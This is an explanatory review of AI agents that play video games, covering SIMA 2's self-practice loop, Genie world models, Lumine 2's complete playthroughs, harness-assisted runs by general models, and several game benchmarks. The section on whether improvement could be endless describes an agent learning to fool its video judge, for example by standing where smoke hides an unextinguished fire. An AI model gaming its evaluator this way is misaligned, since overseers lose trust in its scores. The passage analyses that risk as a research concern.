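The task setter works inside a running copy of the game. The researchers prompt it to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from where it is, and it can change the instruction during play. They can also feed it the agent's recent results, so that it sets more tasks on the agent's weak skills. XLand used filters and thresholds to choose tasks, whereas here the researchers describe what they want in a prompt.

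SIMA 2 then plays, and the judge receives the video and the instruction. It has no access to the game's internal state. Following a written rubric, it gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and also how directly it did so, which means that unnecessary actions lose marks. Four attempts at putting out a campfire might go like this, with invented scores:

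| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks past the campfire and opens the inventory | 10 | No |
| 2 | Walks to the campfire and stands beside it | 35 | No |
| 3 | Wanders round the camp, then puts the fire out | 60 | Yes |
| 4 | Walks straight to the fire and puts it out | 90 | Yes |

A pass-or-fail check would give the first two attempts the same result. Graded scores can show that the second came closer, which gives the agent something to learn from before it succeeds.

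Finally, SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the improved agent plays again to produce more of them. Bolton and colleagues do not give the formula for updating the weights from the scores, so it is unclear how much the agent learns from its failures.

The researchers wrote the rubric by adjusting the judge's prompt until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings. The scheme assumes that judging an attempt is easier than playing. Without game training, Gemini Pro succeeded on only 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, and the smaller Flash-Lite on 3.2%. A model that plays this badly may still judge attempts reasonably well.

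### Practice in ASKA

The researchers first tried the loop in ASKA, the Viking village game they had kept out of SIMA 2's training. To see whether practice alone improved the agent, they left out the task setter and used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu.

SIMA 2 at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of these tasks, but did so on all of them after repeated rounds of practice. It learned to put out a campfire and to find objects it had not recognised before, including the rain collector. Its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

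That last comparison favours the agent, because it had practised the same tasks and the judge that scored the final results had also scored its training. The human players had no such training. They lost marks for directness if they paused to look around or took a scenic route, while the agent had many rounds to learn what scored well under the rubric. The result does show that the agent improved a great deal by the judge's standard. Bolton and colleagues already had separate checks for ASKA that read the text on the screen, but they do not report scores on them, which would have shown how much of the gain was independent of the judge.

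In the second experiment, the researchers added the task setter and prompted it to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in ASKA: gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which looks quite different from those in SIMA 2's training games. The task setter kept setting crafting tasks, and the agent eventually learned to craft.

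To test the result, a person started a new game and gave the agent step-by-step instructions towards getting the player's first villager. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 had and built a shelter within an hour.

This is better evidence than the rising scores, even though it is only a demonstration. An agent can't get a shelter in ASKA just by appearing to build one on video, so the judge must have been accurate enough to teach it some real crafting. But the person giving instructions knew what to build and in what order, so the experiment shows that the agent had learned the separate skills and is little evidence of whether it could plan the hour itself. Bolton and colleagues also don't compare the task setter with a simpler source of tasks, such as a list written by an ASKA player, which would probably have included crafting too.

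### Practice in Genie 3

ASKA is a single game with a limited number of things to build. Genie 3 generates worlds from a text description or a starting image, which gives agents many more places to practise. It is hard to avoid using the video judge in these worlds, because they have no inventory or quest log for a program to read.

Bolton and colleagues generated two groups of photorealistic worlds, one urban and one natural. SIMA 2 practised in the urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the researchers then tested it in the natural ones, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also did better than the original agent on most of the natural tasks.

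The agent did not practise in the natural scenes, so this experiment avoids one of the problems with the ASKA scores. The natural scenes are also genuinely different from the practice scenes. However, the tasks were mostly navigation, and finding a mushroom in a wood takes much the same skills as finding a lollipop in a shop. In both, the agent has to look around, recognise the object and walk to it. Some of the gain may also come from the rubric's penalty for unnecessary actions, since an agent that had only learned to walk straight to its target and stop would score higher in any scenery.

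The experiment matters mainly because it worked at all. Bolton and colleagues call it the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. On a very small scale, it combines the two parts that *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* had proposed putting together seventeen months earlier.

### Whether the improvement could be endless

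Bolton and colleagues write that their agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3 similarly described training agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. An unlimited supply of tasks leads to unlimited improvement only if the scores stay accurate as the tasks get harder, and there are reasons to doubt that they would.

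Suppose the agent puts out the campfire in 2 of every 100 attempts, and the judge passes every real success but also 5% of the failures. The judge then passes about seven attempts, about five of which are failures. Once the agent succeeds 60 times in 100, the same judge passes 60 real successes and only 2 failures. If a judge's error rate is constant, its passes are therefore least reliable when a skill is new, which is when the agent most needs guidance.

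Random false passes may do little harm, because they reward a different behaviour each time, but consistent ones are worse. If the judge always scores a fire hidden by smoke as extinguished, training will make the agent stand where smoke blocks the view more often. Bolton and colleagues matched the judge's scores to human preferences on a small set of recordings. This is a reasonable check on ordinary attempts, but it can't show how well the judge would score an agent that has trained for many rounds on the judge's own scores. They report no cheating of this kind, but they don't describe a test for it either. An obvious test would be to have people rate a sample of the practised agent's videos, as they did for SIMA 2's other results.

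Using Gemini in all three roles adds to the risk. If Gemini mistakes another object for a rain collector, the task setter may set a task based on that mistake, the agent may go to the wrong object, and the judge may mark the task as complete. A person or a check against the game's own records would catch the error, but a similar model might not.

The task setter is also less independent than the word "endlessly" implies. It concentrated on crafting and building because people who knew ASKA specified which kinds of skill mattered. Setting practice tasks is in any case different from having one's own goals. A task setter that could identify useful skills in an unfamiliar game without this guidance would be a stronger result, and feeding it the agent's scores is a step in that direction. But those scores come from the judge, so the judge's mistakes would also misdirect the choice of tasks.

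Endless learning would also require the agent to keep what it already knows. SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's other abilities during its original training on games. It scored 19.5% lower than the plain model on a test of graduate-level science questions, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 8.4% lower on coding. Bolton and colleagues consider these losses modest, and they are small compared with those in some other projects, where training on actions wiped out a model's ability to hold a conversation. But they come from a single course of training, and nobody has reported what happens after practice in twenty games in a row, or whether the agent that mastered ASKA's crafting menu still plays Valheim as well as before.

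So far the loop has run in one commercial game and one collection of generated scenes. On the fixed ASKA tasks, the agent improved until it scored above the pass mark on every task. These experiments were too short to show whether a task setter could keep proposing tasks worth learning for a hundred times as long.

### What Genie 4 adds

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. It generates sound along with images, and its physics and human movement are more realistic. Users can also change a world while it is running by typing a description. Hadsell and colleagues give examples such as changing the weather or adding characters. This live editing may be the most useful addition for training agents. The task setter in ASKA could change only the instruction, whereas one connected to Genie 4 could change the world during a task, for example by flooding the path or adding a stranger.

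The main limit is time. Hadsell and colleagues say that Genie 4 supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) puts the longest consistent scene at two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. Two minutes is also the length of an XLand episode. It is enough for a short task such as finding a mushroom, but the shelter in ASKA took up to an hour.

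Genie 4 has other limits that would affect what an agent could learn in its worlds. Objects can shift or change as a simulation runs, especially when the viewer moves around, so an agent would have less reason to learn to remember where it leaves things. Text is often legible only if the description of the world included it, so Genie 4 would be a poor place to practise reading menus, an ability that helped SIMA 2 in games it had never played. Genie 4 also has trouble simulating several independent characters at once, so it can't yet replace XLand's multiplayer games.

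In one robotics demonstration, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. This shows that a language model can steer a generated world, as a task setter would need to, but Hadsell and colleagues don't describe any agent learning from it. They list worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application of Genie 4. As of early December 2026 there was no public report of an agent trained in Genie 4, so the navigation tasks in Genie 3 remain the main evidence that a game-playing agent can improve by practising in generated worlds.

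## Playing whole games from start to finish

Most of the tasks SIMA 2 did well on took seconds. It spent an hour getting as far as a shelter in ASKA, with a person telling it what to do next throughout. A big story-driven commercial game can take a human player more than twenty hours. In December 2026 a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University released Lumine 2, an agent that played the main story of one such game, Cyberpunk 2077, from beginning to end in 23.7 hours. Three months earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours.

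Although the times are similar, Lumine 2 learned from recorded gameplay and plays at normal speed, while Astra played through software that paused the game whenever the model was computing its next action.

### What changes when a game lasts for hours

An agent that has ten seconds to pick up a rock can usually see everything it needs on the screen. Over several hours of play, it also has to remember things that are no longer visible, such as which rooms it has searched, which way of fighting a boss has failed, and what a character said about a locked door an hour ago.

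The simplest remedy is to keep the agent's whole history in view. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates long text-based adventure games to test how well agents learn while they play. It reports that an agent with this kind of memory explored objects more thoroughly than the three other types of agent tested, because it could check which objects it hadn't tried. GPT-5 did best with this kind of memory, but still did worse than people.

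If a language model rereads the whole history of a game on every turn, the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the game's length. At 500 new tokens (units such as word fragments) per turn, a thousand turns require 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 250 million tokens of reading. Two thousand turns require about a billion. Images need far more tokens than short text descriptions, so an agent that plays from the screen for a day can't keep everything it sees in its history.

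Mistakes are the other difficulty. If one failure ended the game, an agent that gets through each stage of a 200-stage story 95% of the time would finish about once in 28,500 attempts (0.95²⁰⁰). Commercial games let the player reload from a recent point, so the same agent would need only about 211 attempts at individual stages to finish the story. This assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. An agent that misreads a puzzle the same way every time will never get past it.

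The agent also has to know what to do next. In most of SIMA 2's tests, a typed instruction specified this, but typing one every ten seconds for a day would be impractical.

### Agents trained on gameplay, up to Lumine

Several groups scaled up SIMA's approach of taking in screen images and outputting key presses. Game-TARS, a 2025 model from ByteDance, was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from operating systems, websites and simulated games. It used a keyboard and mouse in all of them, so experience with one program could help with another. It did well on benchmarks in Minecraft, browser-based 3D games and first-person shooters, often better than general-purpose models of its size, but these benchmarks tested separate tasks rather than complete games.

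For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos covering more than 1,000 games and extracted the players' actions automatically, which avoids paying people to play. But NitroGen takes no language input, so users can't give it instructions.

The first of these agents to play for hours was Lumine, which ByteDance's Seed research group trained on Genshin Impact, a large fantasy role-playing game. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the agent looked at the screen five times a second, sent keyboard and mouse actions thirty times a second, and reasoned in words only when it needed to. It completed the five-hour story of Mondstadt, the game's first region, about as efficiently as people do. According to Hussey's blog post, also titled *Lumine*, one mission took the agent 56 minutes, compared with 53 for expert players and 78 for novices. Lumine also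 played some games that were new to it without further training.

In October 2026, a team that included researchers from miHoYo, the developer of Genshin Impact, released GameScaling, a family of models that play games with a keyboard and mouse, according to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026).

### How Lumine 2 remembers and keeps up

Zou (2026) reports in *Lumine 2* that the new agent trained on over 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games, an average of about 75 hours per game. It started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba that is small by current standards, and trained on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

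Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) summarises the developers' documentation for Lumine 2. The model receives a system prompt written for the specific game, a task instruction, and five screenshots a second, and it outputs one keyboard or mouse action every 200 milliseconds. It can write out its reasoning before acting, and in the recommended mode it does so only when needed.

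The agent's memory holds the last 120 screenshots, which cover 24 seconds of play, and up to 15 passages of its own earlier reasoning, which reach back several minutes. Both fit in a context of 128,000 tokens. For anything older than the screenshots, the agent has only these passages.

If a character mentions that a keycard is in the bar downstairs, Lumine 2 keeps the images of the conversation, including any subtitles, for 24 seconds. If it also writes "the keycard is in the bar" in its reasoning, it keeps that note for several more minutes. It loses the information if it writes nothing or gets into a long enough fight on the way down. A 23.7-hour run produces about 427,000 screenshots, and the agent never has more than 120 of them at once.

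The memory also has to be fast. A model of this kind saves its computations for the material it has already processed, so adding a new screenshot takes little compute. Removing an old one can take a lot, because the saved results for everything after it may depend on it. A sliding window removes one old item for each new one, so it has to redo this work constantly. A sawtooth window instead lets the history grow to a limit and then drops a large part of it at once, which takes a lot of compute but happens rarely. The developers' method, Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid (SASH), combines the two and can run for as long as the game lasts.

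With this method, an average step takes 136 milliseconds, within the 200 available. It runs on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from Nvidia, which also runs the game. The same trade-off between memory and speed led SIMA 2's designers to accept a short memory.

Lumine 2 sends its inputs to the whole computer, as a person would, not just to the game window. According to the documentation, users should run it under supervision, on a separate computer or a virtual machine that holds no personal data.

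### What Lumine 2 finished

Besides Cyberpunk 2077, Lumine 2 completed the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and Genshin Impact's Mondstadt story in 14.3 hours. The original Lumine finished Mondstadt in five hours, but Lumine 2 started from a fresh account. This probably explains most of the difference, because the game locks later chapters until a player reaches a certain rank, so a new player has to do other things in between. In the online game World of Warcraft, Lumine 2 raised a new character to level 31 in 21 hours.

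Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares the agent's 23.7 hours with the 27.3 hours that an average player needs according to HowLongToBeat, a website that collects completion times. The times don't show which of them plays better, because people also spend time exploring, reading and looking at the scenery. Faisal also notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no count of retries, so it is unclear whether 23.7 hours was a typical run or the best of several, or how often the agent had to reload.

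Lumine 2 finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 with its own plot and part of the city, although the training data included none of the expansion. This is the most informative result about generality, but the controls, menus, combat and map markers were familiar from the original game. Of the kinds of unseen task that researchers use, the expansion is closest to a new map under known rules, though it is much longer than such tests usually are.

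Entirely new games are harder. The developers evaluated Lumine 2 on 35 games, 14 of them absent from training, and Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in unseen titles such as Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero. This goes well beyond SIMA 2's tests in ASKA and Minecraft, where the agent attempted one short task at a time, but it is a much weaker result than finishing a game. The measure doesn't distinguish an agent that was still advancing when the test stopped from one that had been stuck for some time. In most of the 35 games, including many it trained on, Lumine 2 is credited with progress but not completion.

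Zou concludes that low-level control (moving, aiming and pressing the right key) is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures suggest weaknesses in memory and in the kind of in-context learning AdA showed.

Lumine 2's design makes that plausible. If a boss fight takes four minutes, Lumine 2 may have notes on its last attempt but little or nothing on the five before that. AdA could learn from several failures in a row partly because its trials lasted at most 40 seconds each, so they all fit in its memory. People who play Cyberpunk 2077 for a day are much better at it by evening, but Lumine 2's skill comes almost entirely from training, and it finishes the story with the same weights and the same few minutes of memory it had at the start.

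Lumine 2 could finish a story lasting a day despite its limited memory, probably because the game stores most of the information the agent needs. Cyberpunk 2077 keeps a journal of current missions, marks the next destination on the map, lists what the player is carrying and saves the player's position. If the agent's memory no longer includes why it went to a bar, it can read the objective on the screen. If this explanation is right, Lumine 2 should do worst in games that require players to keep track of things themselves, such as detective games or mazes without a map.

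### General-purpose models and their harnesses

A general-purpose model can already read menus, follow a plot and plan, so it doesn't need 10,000 hours of recorded play. But it lacks a way to see the game and press its buttons quickly enough. The software around the model, called a harness, provides these, and harnesses differ greatly in how much they provide.

This kind of play first drew a large audience with Pokémon. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, while an older Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in a run organised by an independent developer. The developer's harness read map information from the game's memory and let Gemini call specially prompted copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. The game also helped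 because it waits for the player to press a button, so a model loses nothing by thinking for a minute.

Portal doesn't wait. The player walks through a series of test chambers and shoots linked holes in the walls, often stepping into one in order to fly out of the other at speed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze got Astra through it in September 2026. The harness did four things:

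- it paused the game while Astra was thinking;
- it sent Astra screenshots;
- it sent information about the position of the player's character, which a human player has to judge by eye;
- it resumed the game to carry out whatever sequence of inputs Astra had chosen, then paused it again.

Astra made 3,336 calls to this software. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, or about 17 cents a call, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. With the pauses cut out, the video lasts about two hours, so the game was running for about a twelfth of the 24 hours. On average, Astra thought for more than 20 seconds and then played for about two seconds.

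| | Lumine 2 in Cyberpunk 2077 | GPT-6 Astra in Portal |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 10,000 hours of recorded gameplay | General training |
| Information | Screenshots, a prompt for the game and a task | Screenshots and the character's position |
| The game during thinking | Keeps running | Stops |
| Time spent playing | 23.7 hours | About 2 of 24 hours |
| Computing | One consumer graphics card | OpenAI's servers, $571 at list prices |

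The pause matters most because it meant Astra never had to react to anything. It only had to work out the right inputs for jumps that take a person several tries to time. Portal came out in 2007, and written solutions to every chamber are easy to find online, so Astra may have known roughly what to do in many rooms before it saw them. It still had to work out where it was standing and turn a solution into exact movements, for over 3,000 steps, without human help. CozyBlaze says that many problems remain and that the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

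### GameWorld and GTAGym

A single run can show that an agent can do something, but measuring how often it succeeds takes many tasks and many attempts under the same conditions.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks from 34 browser games, including endless runners, platform games, puzzles and simulations. Each task has a numerical target, and a program reads the game's internal state to check whether the agent reached it, so the score doesn't depend on a model or a person judging a video. The benchmark scores partial progress as well as success.

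GameWorld runs every model in the same harness, which provides the rules, the controls, the task and a fixed answer format, and shows the model its last few rounds of screenshots, reasoning and actions. Some models send raw key presses and mouse clicks, while others choose named actions such as "move left", which a program converts into key presses. The game pauses while the model decides, as Portal did.

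Ouyang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and interface. The agents often made partial progress, but even the best performed far below humans. They were relatively good at quick-reaction games and symbolic puzzles, and weak at timing, spatial navigation and long tasks that required coordinating several things. The good results on quick reactions come from a version of the games that pauses while the model reasons. In a separate test without pauses, a model's reasoning time can make a correct move arrive too late.

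*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 75 story missions from Grand Theft Auto V, a crime game set in a large city, into stages and makes 150 tasks from them. Forty-seven are aiming tasks on still images from the game. For the other 103, the researchers rebuilt the situations in their own 3D environment, with the same kinds of goal but different streets, so the agents were not playing the actual game. The environment pauses while the model decides, and each turn moves it forward by at most one second.

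In the harder version of the benchmark, the instruction appears only in the first screenshot, as it would in the game. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 70.9% of the tasks and people on 89.8%. The average conceals very different results for different skills:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on foot, in water, indoors or climbing | 100 | 100 |
| Following someone | 94.4 | 100 |
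| Sniping | 81.2 | 95.7 |
| Shooting | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| Driving a route | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Intercepting a moving target | 41.0 | 82.1 |
| Evading pursuers | 25.0 | 81.3 |
| Flying | 8.3 | 45.8 |

Astra had no trouble where the surroundings stayed still, and did worst where it had to steer something fast or respond to others who were also moving. This is nearly the opposite of what Zou found for Lumine 2, which has good control but poor memory. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of system. A general-purpose model has knowledge and reasoning but little practice at steering, while an agent trained on gameplay has practised mostly that. Chen and colleagues tested six general-purpose models and no agent like Lumine 2, so how such an agent would score on the same tasks is unknown.

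Memory affected these scores too. The easier version of the benchmark gives the instruction as text, and its harness keeps at most ten rounds of history, then drops the oldest five. The harder version gives the instruction in a screenshot and uses Codex, OpenAI's harness for software agents, which compresses old history. All six models scored 0.9 to 10 percentage points higher in the harder version, and Astra's success at interception rose from 5% to 41%, although the results varied widely between runs. Reading the instruction from a screenshot shouldn't help the models, so the gain probably comes from the harness.

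Chen and colleagues also tried to give a general-purpose model the practice it lacks. They used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on automatically generated tasks that involved moving on foot. The training took place entirely outside Grand Theft Auto V, but the model's success rate in the game rose from 15% to 23%, which is still low.

Neither benchmark has tasks nearly as long as a whole game. A task in GTAGym's 3D environment allows at most 300 turns of up to a second each, or five minutes of game time. Evidence about long play therefore comes from a few complete runs with no failure rates, while reliability has been measured on short segments of play. The scores will also become outdated quickly. The newest OpenAI models Chen and colleagues tested were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, not GPT-6.2 Astra.

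### The goals that come with the game

During its 23.7 hours in Cyberpunk 2077, Lumine 2 must have pursued hundreds of goals, such as meeting a contact, stealing a file or getting out of a building. The game's writers chose nearly all of them. Each mission ends by pointing to the next, and the current objective stays on the screen. The user's instruction can be as short as "complete the main story" because the game provides the intermediate goals.

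The same is true of the other runs. Every chamber in Portal has an exit, and the player's next task is always to reach it. World of Warcraft has no single story to finish, but its characters hand out quests suited to the player's level. Even GTAGym, which cuts its missions into pieces, keeps the original mission's goal.

An agent that follows a chain of missions for a day has shown that it can keep going, recover from failure and recognise when its objective has changed, but it has rarely had to decide what is worth doing. Minecraft tests that better because it has no missions. The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon had to work out the intermediate steps themselves, although a person set the final goal. A comparable test for Lumine 2 would be to give it a goal in Cyberpunk 2077 that no mission leads to, such as earning as much money as possible without hurting anyone, and see whether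 it is still working towards that goal several hours later.

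## One general agent or many specialised ones

Lumine 2 had trained on gameplay and GPT-6 Astra had not, and each did well on tasks the other had difficulty with. One general system may therefore not be the right choice for someone who needs a game played well. The usual argument for a generalist is that it performs nearly as well as specialists. SIMA outperformed its specialists, but they had limited data. A harder test is to compare a generalist with the best system built for a particular game.

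### General models against models trained to play

In 2025, Gemini models without game training scored 3.2% and 7.0% on SIMA 2's tasks, even after the researchers had worked hard on prompts to get the models to write their actions in the right format. Bolton and colleagues concluded that the ability to act in a 3D world doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images, and that developers have to train for it separately.

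That training also reduced some of the base model's ability in coding, mathematics and science. The losses, between 8% and 20%, are relative, so a model that had answered 60 of 100 mathematics questions correctly would now answer about 51. After imitating human play, the model was 25.5% below its starting point in mathematics, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss. In coding and science, reinforcement learning made the results slightly worse. These losses matter to anyone who hopes that one model will play games and do everything else as well, though not to a studio that only wants a game player.

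General models have improved a great deal since those 2025 figures. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) tests models with questions about recorded gameplay. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 62.8%, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2%. On the hardest questions, which ask for the exact keyboard and mouse actions, Astra scored 69.4%.

General models have done less well in other tests. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which uses Game Boy games, the best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 49.3%. Models were often better at using menus than at walking around, and they had trouble with precise alignment on the screen and with timing. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes 50 games of Pac-Man in which GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, had one life, chose single moves and never cleared the maze. When the harness offered it whole routes to choose from, it cleared 10 games of 50 from images and 14 from a text version of the maze.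 The model was the same each time, so the improvement came from software written for Pac-Man.

None of these tests repeats SIMA 2's tasks, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 7.0%. A current general model would probably do far better on those tasks, at least if the game paused while the model chose each action.

### Games that don't wait

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, xAI's planned model, and the best human team in League of Legends, a real-time game between two teams of five. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would watch the monitor through a camera, and its reactions and clicking speed would be limited to human levels. Musk also wrote that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. According to lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5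 to play against the "best human team"* (2025), the reigning world champions, T1, replied that they were ready.

A year later, *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) measured how general models cope with much simpler parts of the game. The benchmark has 36 tasks, each with a different character and a limit of 5 to 20 minutes. In one, the agent must buy a particular item within seven minutes, and in another it must kill an enemy character within nine minutes while dying no more than once. The agent receives screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard, and the match continues while it thinks. Only ten tasks include enemy characters, which the game's beginner-level bots control.

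Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, completed nine.

| Model and reasoning effort | Tasks completed | Seconds per response | Responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 25.0% | 7.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 25.0% | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16.7% | 16.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 13.9% | 8.9 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low | 5.6% | 2.8 | 89.8 |

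More reasoning didn't help any of the three models, and for Astra it meant longer waits and fewer chances to act. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since DeepSeek's model responded quickly but often clicked in the wrong place. Across all settings, 38 of the 40 successful runs involved collecting resources or developing the character, and the other two required reaching a certain level without dying too often. All 45 checks for killing an enemy character failed.

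In one run, Astra took a screenshot while its character, Warwick, was fighting monsters, then took 145 seconds to respond. By then Warwick had killed a monster, died and returned to base, and the game was showing an inactivity warning. The click Astra had aimed at the fight landed on the warning. Yu notes that the records don't prove that the delay alone caused the failure.

In fast competitive games, general models still play far worse than specialised agents did years ago. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, which, like League of Legends, is played by two teams of five, and AlphaStar outranked nearly every active StarCraft II player. Nobody has matched a general model against either, and Yu warns that LOLPlay scores don't imply any particular strength against trained systems. OpenAI Five also had an easier job because it received the state of the match through a programming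 interface instead of reading the screen. Even so, it won full matches against the best players in the world, while the general model tested on LOLPlay couldn't reliably complete a beginner's tasks.

### Planning slowly and acting quickly

A general model that understands the game but responds too slowly can plan while a faster system handles the fighting. SIMA 2 has already been used this way, carrying out instructions from Gemini Pro.

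*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further in Minecraft. Its planner, a vision-language model with nine billion parameters, runs once per task. It looks at the scene and splits an instruction such as "collect oak logs across the river" into ordered steps. For each step, the system stores the planner's internal numerical summary. A much smaller network, the controller, uses that summary and about one second of recent images to choose keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. The controller learned from about 100 hours of human play.

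On tasks that required killing an animal or a zombie, TaskFrame succeeded 51% of the time, against 31% for the next best system, a Minecraft model that outputs its actions directly. Both broke blocks successfully almost every time. To check that the controller was using its goal, Wang and colleagues tested it with an empty goal and with the wrong goal. Success at killing fell to 25% with the empty goal and 13% with the wrong one.

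Two other results suggest that specialised training is more useful for the controller than for the planner. General-purpose Gemini models, without task-specific training, were better than TaskFrame's own planner at breaking instructions into steps. When Wang and colleagues gave the controller correct instructions written by people, its predictions of players' actions improved only slightly, so the remaining errors were mostly in the controller and a better general model would not fix them. TaskFrame also cannot detect when a step is finished, so a separate procedure has to switch it to the next one, and it does not replan after a failure.

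In *AutoRPG*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) separated planning from fighting completely. They wanted to test mobile role-playing games automatically, which requires fights that look like a person's. Before a fight, a language model reads about the monster, searches the web, and picks a team of characters and an order of attacks. Five small modules then carry out the fight without the language model. They track the monster, attack, move, dodge, and recover when the character is stuck, for example frozen in ice.

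Lin and colleagues ran ten fights from Genshin Impact ten times each. AutoRPG won every attempt at the eight fights they rated easy, medium or hard. NitroGen, a generalist trained on videos of more than 1,000 games, removed 62% of the monster's health in the easiest fight and at most 7% in any other. An ordinary script written for the game did far better, dealing full damage in six of the eight fights that AutoRPG won. All the systems used the team that AutoRPG's language model had chosen, so the differences in results came from how they fought.

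AutoRPG is only partly general. Its monster-tracking module needed between 1,000 and 2,750 labelled images of each monster, and this preparation probably explains much of its lead over NitroGen. In the two very hard fights, AutoRPG removed only 26% and 18% of the boss's health. In two other games it again did at least as well as its rivals, though it won only 40% of its attempts at the hard fight in Wuthering Waves.

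Both designs use the general model for the part of the job that allows time for reasoning. This makes a generalist more practical in a fast game, but it requires adding a specialist.

### A general model as the builder of specialists

A general model can also write a specialised agent. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) a description of a game, a raw interface to it and an empty file. Each agent could play the game any number of times, with no time limit, and write any code. It received no starter code or examples of good play. When the agent decided it was finished, Huang and Xiao tested the program in the file on versions of the game that the agent had never encountered. The program had to play without further calls to the model.

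They used three main games. One was a roguelike, in which the player explores randomly generated levels and usually gets one life. Huang and Xiao had written it privately, so no model could have read about it in training. The others were StarCraft II and a version of Civilization, a strategy game in which players build up rival nations over many turns. The table gives average success rates for the finished programs.

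| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 39% | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" opponent | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating opponent | – | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent at normal difficulty | – | 5% | 100% |

Results varied widely between sessions, which the averages do not show. Astra's three programs for the strongest StarCraft II opponent, which the game allows to cheat, won 16, 5 and 12 out of 16 games.

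The agents couldn't do this just from what they knew about games. When they had to write the roguelike program in one attempt, the best average was 27%, and access to the game added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model. In one StarCraft II session, an agent noticed that its program had won just before the time limit. It reran the match with extra logging and found that its army had lost track of the enemy's buildings and was wandering. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the next win took 67% less time. The finished program won 14 of its 16 test games.

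Finding the cause of a problem didn't guarantee a good program. In one Civilization session, new settlers kept dying, and the agent twice built escorts to protect them from attack. It then learned from the game's log that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food and fixed that, but its final program won only 2 of 16 games. Another agent worked on Civilization for about 190 hours and wrote and tested some 300 versions, but its program won no games.

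Huang and Xiao trace part of the trouble to poor testing. In 65 of 91 roguelike sessions that the agent ended itself, it did its last check only on versions of the game it had already used. They paused some Claude Fable 5 sessions and continued each one twice, once with new test games and once with the old ones. The new games led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by 12.4 points on average. The same experiment with two other models showed no clear benefit.

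Astra's finished programs are single-game agents, like AlphaZero's chess network, and a user can't ask one of them to try a different goal. Its best program for the strongest StarCraft II opponent also won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, but the programs it wrote against the Elite opponent won at most one game in six at a higher level. Its Civilization programs won 74% of decided games under seven other sets of conditions, and did worst when a second opponent joined. They couldn't play StarCraft II at all.

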